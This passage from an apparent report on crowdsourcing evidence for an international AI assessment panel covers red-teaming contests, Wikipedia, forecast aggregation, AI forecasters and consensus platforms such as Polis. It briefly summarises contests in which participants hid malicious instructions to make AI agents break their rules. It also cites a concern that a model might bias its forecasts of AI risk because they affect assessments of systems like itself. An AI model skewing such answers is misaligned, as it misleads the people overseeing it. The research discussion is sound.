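
The best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Participants had 50 minutes each to attack eight language models without knowing which was which. They submitted the conversations they thought had worked, and judges decided whether each one met the challenge. According to the organisers' *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024), 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations, of which about 15% succeeded.

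One embarrassing conversation is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. When DEF CON repeated the exercise in 2024, participants had to show that the documentation of OLMo, an open model, needed correcting. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 hackers took part, and that a panel from OLMo's developer judged their reports and paid for those it accepted. The developer's staff knew the model best, but they had an interest in what the panel decided.

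Neither event covered neglected languages well. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recruited participants from nine Asian countries for a challenge in late 2024 and published the results in 2025. The participants looked for cultural bias in four models, in both English and their own languages. Recruiting by country is slower than opening a website to anyone, but it reaches people who would be unlikely to attend a hacker convention.

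The largest recent contests have focused on agents, AI systems that can act through other software. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. More than 60,000 attacks, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across models.

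These percentages are useful for comparing models that faced the same attackers, but they are not the odds of failure in ordinary use, where few people try to make a model fail. Contestants can reuse a trick that works, so 60,000 successful attacks may involve far fewer distinct flaws.

### Open drafting on Wikipedia

Databases and contests produce raw evidence that someone must turn into a readable account. Wikipedia's volunteers do this without appointed authors. On most pages, an edit appears as soon as its writer saves it. Software and volunteers watch recent changes and undo obvious vandalism, while editors settle harder disputes on the article's discussion page. Every earlier version stays in a public history, so readers can see who changed a sentence and when. Wikipedia forbids original research and requires published sources, so its task is similar to the UN AI Panel's.

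The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005), is more than twenty years old. Jim Giles and colleagues at the journal Nature sent experts 42 pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. The experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia. Britannica disputed the method, and Nature stood by it.

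Later comparisons suggest that accuracy depends on the subject. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring et al., 2014) checked articles on 100 drugs against pharmacology textbooks and found the information 99.7% accurate but only 84% complete. Editors writing about the newest AI systems have no settled textbooks like these to consult. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics and found more slant in Wikipedia than in Britannica. The difference was smaller for articles that volunteers had revised many times.

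Open drafting needs enough competent readers to catch mistakes, and some language editions of Wikipedia do not have them. In 2020, the Guardian reported in *Shock an aw* that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. The articles had been public for years. An openly drafted assessment of AI would probably attract plenty of capable editors in English, but its pages on AI in Nepalese courts, for example, might have one author and no reviewers. Showing the number of independent reviewers beside each page would help readers tell the difference.

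### Evidence that outsiders cannot reach

Much of the decisive evidence stays inside companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or volunteered. Outsiders cannot analyse incidents that a developer records internally, and companies rarely volunteer them. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' stock-market filings and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

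Under new laws, governments receive more of this information, but the public does not. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish the reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's and New York's laws cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and do not require public disclosure either.

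Some evidence should stay out of public view. If a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, posting it in an open database would let others verify the flaw but also use the prompt. The checking methods of Wikipedia and the incident databases require sources that anyone can see, so they don't work for the risks that worry governments most.

A small number of specialists do get access to companies' models. Since 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested some leading models before release under voluntary agreements. Companies also give access to private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, usually with limits on what they may publish. The number of outside evaluators has grown. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues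 (2023) could list only six, and thought that those working with the leading developers looked exclusively at extreme risks. A developer that chooses its own evaluators can also leave out people who would ask about discrimination or jobs.

More people could have access under supervision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent evaluation and "tiered disclosure", in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. The EU's Digital Services Act provides a legal precedent, since it lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms. For AI, a doctor in Lagos could send medical questions in Yoruba to a government institute, whose staff would run them on an unreleased model and return the scores. The doctor would not need to see the model's inner workings or become an employee.

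Open contribution would work well for finding failures in particular languages or professions, where the questions are harmless and local knowledge is scarce. It would be too risky for biological weapons, because each additional tester might leak a dangerous answer. A panel will have to rely on a few vetted specialists there, and outsiders can check little more than who those specialists were, who paid them and whether they were free to publish their conclusions.

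Incident data would be easier to make public. Regulators could remove names and technical details from the reports that companies must already send them, and publish totals by type of harm. If regulators also made companies disclose how many people use each system, outsiders could calculate incident rates instead of counting news stories.

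## How many separate judgements become one estimate

Even with better incident data, people who read the same evidence will draw different conclusions. Panel members deal with this by negotiating a sentence that most of them can accept. The alternative is aggregation, which uses a fixed rule to combine many separate judgements into one estimate. The rule can combine judgements from thousands of people, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Whether the estimate is better than one good specialist's guess depends largely on whether the contributors make different mistakes.

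### When a crowd beats its members

Suppose four people estimate what share of a country's companies will use AI agents next year. They say 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and the true figure turns out to be 50%. Their average is 55%, only 5 points out, although the individuals missed by 10 to 40 points. The reason is an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

(crowd's error)² = average squared error of the individuals − spread of the estimates

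The spread is the average squared distance between each estimate and the crowd's mean. Here the individuals' squared errors average 550 and the spread is 525. The difference is 25, which is 5 squared.

The crowd's squared error can therefore never exceed the average squared error of its members, and the gain from averaging exactly equals the spread of their estimates. A second group might say 70%, 72%, 75% and 76%. Its members are individually about as accurate as those of the first group, with an average squared error of 546. But they all missed in the same direction, the spread is less than 6, and their mean is 23 points out. Someone who saw only the two sets of estimates would probably trust the second group more, because its members agree.

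The identity also applies to Brier scores when the crowd's forecast is the mean of the members' probabilities. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven AI models forecast 104 football matches. Combining their forecasts improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, because the models barely disagreed. Combining forecasts was more useful in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). Its AI system was slightly less accurate than the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone. The system must therefore have made somewhat different mistakes from the bettors.

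A second formula shows how much a larger crowd helps. Let *s* be the standard deviation of one person's error, *r* the correlation between any two people's errors, and *n* the number of people. The variance of their mean is

*s*² (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) *r*)

The first term shrinks as more people join, but the second approaches *r*. The table gives the standard error (the square root of the variance) when each person's error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

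| People | Correlation between errors | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3 | 11.3 points |
| 4,000 | 0.3 | 11.0 points |
| 40 | 0.15 | 8.3 points |
| 6 | 0.15 | 10.8 points |

Going from 40 people to 4,000 barely improves the estimate, while halving the correlation between their errors improves it a lot. Six people with the lower correlation do slightly better than 4,000 with the higher one. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but assessors of AI risk read many of the same papers and company announcements, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the UN AI Panel wanted better estimates from its 40 members, having them write down their answers before they talk, or adding people with different data, would help more than inviting thousands of volunteers who follow the same news.

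Adding people can also make the combined estimate worse if they are worse at the task. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

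### Five forecasts, several answers

Someone has to choose the rule for combining the answers. Suppose five specialists estimate the probability of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 17.6%, while the median, or middle answer, is 5%.

A third rule uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The five forecasts become odds of 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is about 0.0835. Dividing this by 1.0835 gives a probability of 7.7%.

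The rules also react differently when one person changes an answer:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.6% | 5% | 7.7% |
| Lowest falls from 1% to 0.01% | 17.4% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Highest rises from 60% to 95% | 24.6% | 5% | 12.2% |

The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are. This limits the damage from a careless answer or a few fake accounts, but it also discards what a well-informed outlier knows. The geometric mean of odds uses every answer, and treats the step from 1% down to 0.01% as being as large as the step from 1% up to about 50%. That makes sense if the respondent has studied the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. But a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

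None of these rules is best for every question. An organiser who picks the rule after seeing the answers can choose whether to publish 5% or 18%, so an assessment body should announce its rule beforehand and publish all the answers. With opinions this far apart, a government would learn more from the range than from any single figure.

### Surveys, Delphi rounds, tournaments and platforms

The simplest way to collect judgements is to survey experts once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews surveys that asked AI researchers when AI will broadly match human abilities. The median answer was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether the estimate changed because researchers had learned from recent progress or because they had fallen into an old habit of predicting such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Only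 the 2023 answer, 24 years ahead, fits that habit, since the earlier one was 43 years ahead.

Surveys are quick and keep answers fairly independent, but the wording can sway the result. In a public survey linked to a forecasting tournament in 2022, people estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that they expected experts and practised forecasters to be less susceptible. That is plausible, though even a hundredth of the effect would change an estimate by a factor of 10,000.

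In the Delphi method, a facilitator puts the same questions to a group of experts over several rounds. The experts answer anonymously and give their reasons. After each round, the facilitator sends everyone a summary, and the experts may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group by reputation alone. One review notes that researchers have used Delphi for several questions about AI, but that the rounds are slow and experts drop out. Some researchers now use generative AI to speed up the process.

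Convergence in a Delphi exercise is easy to mistake for accuracy. If the first four people in the companies example each moved halfway towards their average, they would say 42.5%, 47.5%, 57.5% and 72.5%. They would look much surer, but their average would still be 55%. Discussion helps only if people with better reasons persuade the others. Publishing the first-round estimates beside the final ones would let readers see who moved.

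Forecasting tournaments add a test against events. Organisers ask questions that have clear deadlines, and score the answers with a rule such as the Brier score, which the first section introduced. The Brier score is a "proper" rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Suppose that a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is

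*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared difference is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating a risk to get attention or playing it down to look sober therefore worsens the forecaster's expected score.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), following work by Murphy in 1973, explains that a Brier score can also be split into three parts. Reliability shows whether events with a forecast of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution shows whether the forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Uncertainty reflects how unpredictable the set of questions is. If a tenth of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 10% every time is perfectly reliable but has no resolution, so their forecasts would do little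 to help a government decide which danger to prepare for.

On an open prediction platform, people can forecast at any time, and the platform publishes a running estimate. This is the most up-to-date of the four procedures, but newcomers can see the current estimate and copy it, which makes their errors more alike. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that such platforms cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and that the answer can depend on a question's fine print.

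| Procedure | Do people answer independently? | Does anyone reward accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Mostly | No |
| Delphi rounds | In the first round only | Usually not |
| Forecasting tournament | Depends on whether organisers allow discussion | Yes, once events settle the questions |
| Open platform | Partly, since the running estimate is visible | Yes, once events settle the questions |

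A body could combine them by asking for private answers first, allowing anonymous discussion afterwards, and scoring both rounds.

### What human forecasters expected of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

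The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The format may partly explain this. In comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant remembered waiting more than a week for replies, and another doubted that written threads suited such complicated questions.

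Selection may have widened the gap. According to the same comments, 51% of the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about such risks. The specialists' median is therefore a poor guide to what specialists in general think.

Events have since settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

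| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups missed in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts cannot remove the error. They were not cautious about technology in general, since they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among specialists, while the actual amount was 10,000 tonnes.

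Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage, since many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, anyone who publishes a crowd's forecast of AI progress should print the extended trend beside it, so readers can see what the crowd added.

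Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median answers to a survey were about right for two tests and fairly close for two more, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. Epoch AI's analyst suspects that the respondents did not extend the existing trend, partly because they expected the problems to be hard.

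The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Asking the same people again helps to separate real changes of mind from changes in who answers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the same institute, compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade and level 8 is a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of respondents moved by no more than one level.

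LEAP's shorter forecasts can go out of date before the survey closes. One question in spring 2026 was about the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluator METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was more than four-fifths of the way from the starting figure to the forecast.

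In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. The report attributes about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, so a government that received only the medians would not know how divided the panel was.

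### AI systems as forecasters

A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer, according to Alexander. AI systems are much easier to consult, and on ordinary short-term questions they now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The public's median forecast had dropped from 2nd to 22nd place in a year.

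By July 2026 several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning and gives the final answer. The difference between this system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), but that doesn't prove they are equally good.

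The superforecasters had expected this to take longer. In February 2026 their median forecast was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute had extended past scores in a straight line and estimated, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that AI would draw level in November 2026. Drawing level is easier than winning, but the trend was again at least as good a guide as the forecasters.

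Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and updated their forecasts very little. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute accepts that its own adjustment for the old data becomes less reliable over time.

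The Metaculus contest avoids this problem because people and bots answer the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team finished 20.03 points behind the professionals. Wilson reports that in the summer of 2026 it trailed by only 0.26 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so part of the bot team's strength comes from combining forecasts.

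A system can score well on a forecasting benchmark without finding anything out for itself. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current price on a prediction market, and Good Judgment notes that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, 442 had done worse than they would have by copying the price. None had reliably beaten the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. An assessor who cites a market, a panel that watches it and an AI system that reads it could easily count one judgement three times.

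Questions about AI itself may suit these systems less well. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models that reason well about science are not reliably good at predicting its progress. A government would also often want a conditional forecast, such as how much a new licensing law would change the risk of an accident. Alexander lists conditional questions among the things AI forecasters have yet to master.

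Asking AI models how dangerous AI models are is also circular. Jackson and colleagues point out that a more capable model might recognise that its answer will affect an assessment of systems like itself, and bias the answer accordingly. They add that policymakers may trust a human expert more even when the AI forecasts better. An assessment body could reduce both problems by using AI for the many routine questions whose answers will soon be known, and asking people to review the AI's estimates of risks from AI.

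### Polling thousands of scientists

Besides forecasting events, an assessment has to state what scientists agree on now. IPCC authors judge this from the literature, while the UN AI Panel simply declares a "broad consensus" among its members. A large poll could test such statements.

In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) describe a quick way they developed to survey scientists. At each institution in their network, a local coordinator emails the scientists a link to a "10 second survey" with one statement and a five-point scale of agreement. Thirty philosophers and social scientists sent invitations to 20,085 scientists in June 2023. Vickers and colleagues report that the response rate was high and few people opted out of future surveys, perhaps because the email came from a colleague and the survey took little time.

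The network later grew from 30 institutions to 80, with about 50,000 researchers, according to Linköping University (2025), one of its members. The organisers had not yet found permanent funding.

A single statement has to be very clear. According to Coda Story, Vickers tested the idea by asking colleagues whether grass is green. They argued about whether colour belongs to objects or to the people looking at them, and the answers were nearly worthless. A statement such as "advanced AI could escape human control" would have the same problem. One physicist might agree because escape is logically possible, while another might disagree because it seems unlikely in the next ten years.

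The larger difficulty is that most of the scientists on such a network don't study AI. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 respondents do, and that only 40% of these specialists agree with a statement, compared with 80% of everyone else. The overall result would be 79% agreement, which would hide the fact that most specialists disagreed. Non-specialists also get much of their information from the same news reports, so their answers are less independent than the sample size suggests. Asking for each respondent's field and publishing the specialists' answers separately would reveal the specialists' disagreement, but it wouldn't make the other answers more independent.

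Opinion outside the field is still worth knowing. If chemists and economists doubt a conclusion that AI researchers accept, a panel may have explained it badly, or the AI researchers may share a blind spot. The survey cannot show which, because respondents give a rating on a five-point scale without reasons. The survey would be most useful for checking whether a panel's claim of consensus holds among specialists who did not help to write the report. Finding statements that opposing camps both accept would require more than counting who agrees.

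### Risks that can happen only once

Scoring rules require known outcomes, preferably many. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival to 2100 would also provide little evidence about which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave extinction a probability of 1% and the specialists 6%, so they gave survival 99% and 94%. The ratio of those survival probabilities is about 1.05, so if humanity is still here in 2100, someone who had thought the two groups equally credible should favour the superforecasters only slightly.

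Jackson and colleagues describe the same dilemma for mathematical models of catastrophic risk. Nobody can validate such a model without observing the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for scoring estimates against outcomes, all of them weaker.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends early-warning indicators, which are short-term questions whose answers should be closely related to the long-term danger but not to each other. Forecasters can build a track record on these questions, but it may not show whose long-term forecasts are more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions settled so far and their views on long-term risks. Knowing who was right about AI benchmarks therefore does not help much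 in choosing between estimates of 1% and 6%.

Indicators may bring opposing sides only slightly closer in the next few years, because the sides seem to disagree mainly about things that those years will not settle. The institute later asked a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics to find the questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point.

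Under reciprocal scoring, another of Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's proposals, organisers divide skilled forecasters at random into separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer. If the teams cannot collude, the best strategy should be to think hard and assume that the others will do the same. Feedback arrives in days rather than decades because nobody has to wait for the event. But the score measures agreement with other good forecasters, who may all be wrong. A superforecaster who in 2022 had given AI a 60% chance of a gold-level result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad would have done badly under reciprocal scoring, because the others averaged 2.3%. Karger and his colleagues accept that such scores are imperfect and want researchers to check them against real outcomes wherever possible.

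LEAP uses a similar substitute when it asks about artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that such AI exists, and the median expert said 80%. A vote of the panellists will settle the question clearly, but the 80% is a forecast of that vote, not of whether such AI will exist. In its first report on LEAP, the institute presented some predictions of how panellists would vote as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios, and changed the wording after readers objected.

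Researchers can also ask forecasters what would follow if a particular event happened first. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of this kind, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how several hypothetical developments in AI research would affect society. Both groups were too small to be representative. Conditional forecasts also cannot be scored if their condition is never met. They are most useful for showing where people disagree, since two people may agree on how quickly AI will speed up research but disagree on whether this would be dangerous.

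Finally, analysts can divide a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one. A cyberattack might require an attacker to find a flaw, write the malicious code, avoid detection and cause damage. Some of these steps are common enough to test. But analysts can go wrong when they combine the estimates. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% of the time when an AI model that manages one step always manages the others. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence, even though an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at the rest. Estimating how the steps are related is laborious, since ten steps form 45 pairs.

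Jackson and colleagues therefore favour using several imperfect models side by side. If the models give different estimates of the expected damage but all rank the same safeguard first, a government can act on the ranking. The shared ranking means little unless the models rest on different assumptions, for the same reason that a crowd's members need to make different mistakes.

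## How online platforms find statements that opposing groups accept

A vote count can hide a split between groups. Suppose that 80% of the people who rate notes about an AI incident belong to camp A and 20% to camp B. In camp A, 90% like note 1, but only 10% of camp B do, while 65% of each camp like note 2. Note 1 wins a simple vote by 74% to 65%, although almost everyone in camp B dislikes it.

Bridging-based ranking would put note 2 first, because it ranks a statement by the support it gets from people who usually disagree. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, compare the formulas of two platforms. Remesh, which the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its support in the least favourable group. Polis multiplies the groups' levels of support together. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X,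 uses a statistical model that needs more explanation. All three prefer note 2:

| Rule | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 74% | 65% |
| Lowest support in any camp (Remesh) | 10% | 65% |
| Support in each camp, multiplied (Polis) | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Note term (Community Notes, simplified) | 0.30 | 0.45 |

This calculation is easy if the organisers know who belongs to which group. Organisers usually name the groups in advance on Remesh, such as Israelis and Palestinians. On Polis and Community Notes, the software has to infer the groups from the votes.

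### Polis

Participants in a Polis conversation see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns the votes into a ranking:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records an agreement as +1, a pass as 0 and a disagreement as −1. Most people vote on only some statements, so it fills each gap with the statement's average vote. It leaves out people who voted fewer than seven times.
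2. It reduces the table to a flat map on which people who vote alike sit close together. The method, principal component analysis, finds the two directions in which participants differ most.
3. It sorts the people on the map into between two and five groups, and picks the number of groups that separates them most cleanly.
4. For each statement, it estimates every group's support as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), and multiplies the results.

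Multiplying the groups' levels of support gives even a small group a near-veto. With three groups, a statement that has 75% support in each scores 0.42, while one with 100% support in two groups and 5% in the third scores 0.05. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority".

The formula can also rank a statement that most of the larger group does not support above one that majorities in both groups support. Blair and colleagues imagine two groups with 70% and 30% of the participants, and statements that 60% of all participants support. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36. One with 43% support in the larger group and 100% in the smaller scores 0.43, so Polis ranks it higher.

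The results also depend on how the software draws the groups. When the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan used Polis to consult people on AI regulation in December 2024, the software found five opinion groups among 104 online voters, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). That is about 21 people per group on average, so a dozen opponents in one group could block a statement. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis was not designed for data like agree-or-disagree votes.

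In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the reported groups from the published votes. The software starts each calculation from the previous result, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. The software also looks for at least two groups, even if the participants broadly agree.

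Blair and colleagues propose a method that does not use fixed groups. To score a statement, it treats each of the other statements as a possible dividing line. It checks whether the statement has support both from people who accepted the other statement and from people who did not, then averages the results over all the dividing lines. On real data, this ranking was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's ranking.

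Organisers influence the result too. In Gelauff's collection, they typically wrote 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. The software shows popular statements more often. Other things equal, a statement that its first ten voters all accepted gets 121 times the weight of one that they all rejected. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. The rule saves people from voting on proposals unlikely to win support, but in a technical assessment it would mean that few participants saw a correct claim that the first few voters disliked.

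### Wiki surveys and the 2023 exercise with OpenAI

In a pairwise wiki survey, participants choose between two ideas at a time. Salganik and Levy built a free website for these surveys, All Our Ideas, which they describe in *Wiki surveys* (2012). Participants see a new pair after each choice and can stop whenever they like. They can also submit ideas, which join the pool if the organisers approve them.

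An idea's score is the estimated chance that it would beat a randomly chosen rival in the eyes of a randomly chosen participant. The website uses a quick approximation:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

A new idea starts at 50, and one with 30 wins and 14 losses scores 67. Under this approximate scoring, someone who votes 100 times has 100 times as much influence as someone who votes once. Salganik and Levy also offer a slower statistical model that corrects for this.

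Wiki surveys do not measure agreement between camps. An idea that 80% of participants always choose and 20% never choose scores 80, while an idea that every participant chooses 65% of the time scores 65. Because participants choose between pairs of ideas, they cannot declare everything important, which helps when a body has to decide what to study first. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) notes that pairwise comparisons may be less useful when the options do not compete.

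Online platforms are also good at finding ideas the organisers missed. New York City began a survey about its sustainability plan in 2010 with 25 ideas of its own and accepted 244 more, mostly from residents. Residents contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas, including a ban on fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. An official said the city would have used the vaguer phrase "protect the watershed" for that idea.

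The Collective Intelligence Project, a US non-profit, applied the method to AI in June 2023. It recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the national population by age, sex, income and region (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). Over two weeks, the participants ranked ways to complete a sentence about making AI safe for the public. The organisers supplied 92 of the 136 statements, and participants supplied the other 44.

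Participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements. The highest-ranked, with a score of 67, was about people relying too much on a technology they do not understand. Statements about oversight, public understanding and governance generally ranked above those about particular dangers, and a call to scrap regulation came last.

In New York, residents' ideas greatly outnumbered the city's, which partly explains their success. Here the organisers' statements outnumbered the participants' by two to one, yet participants' statements took all five top places. That would happen only about 0.3% of the time if authorship made no difference. Participants may simply have expressed common worries in more appealing language. But statements added late tend to collect fewer votes, which makes their scores noisier, so some may have ranked highly by luck.

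The organisers removed statements they thought nobody could act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. They announced their criteria beforehand, but the survey could not measure how many people would have supported a halt.

OpenAI had agreed to consider the results. It sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, met six participants at a roundtable and wrote a one-page response. The company agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed work it had already started, but it did not commit to any specific change. The exercise produced a usable ranking of public concerns in two weeks, but it was not meant to show, and could not show, how likely any of the dangers were.

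The Collective Intelligence Project has since extended its work beyond the United States with its Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations that each involve roughly 1,000 people from many countries. By repeating the consultations, the project can track how concerns change as AI improves. But 1,000 people spread evenly over 50 countries would be 20 from each, far too few to represent any one country.

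### Community Notes

Twitter, now X, began testing Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok have since adopted versions of the system.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula that predicts how a rater *u* will rate a note *n*:

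predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

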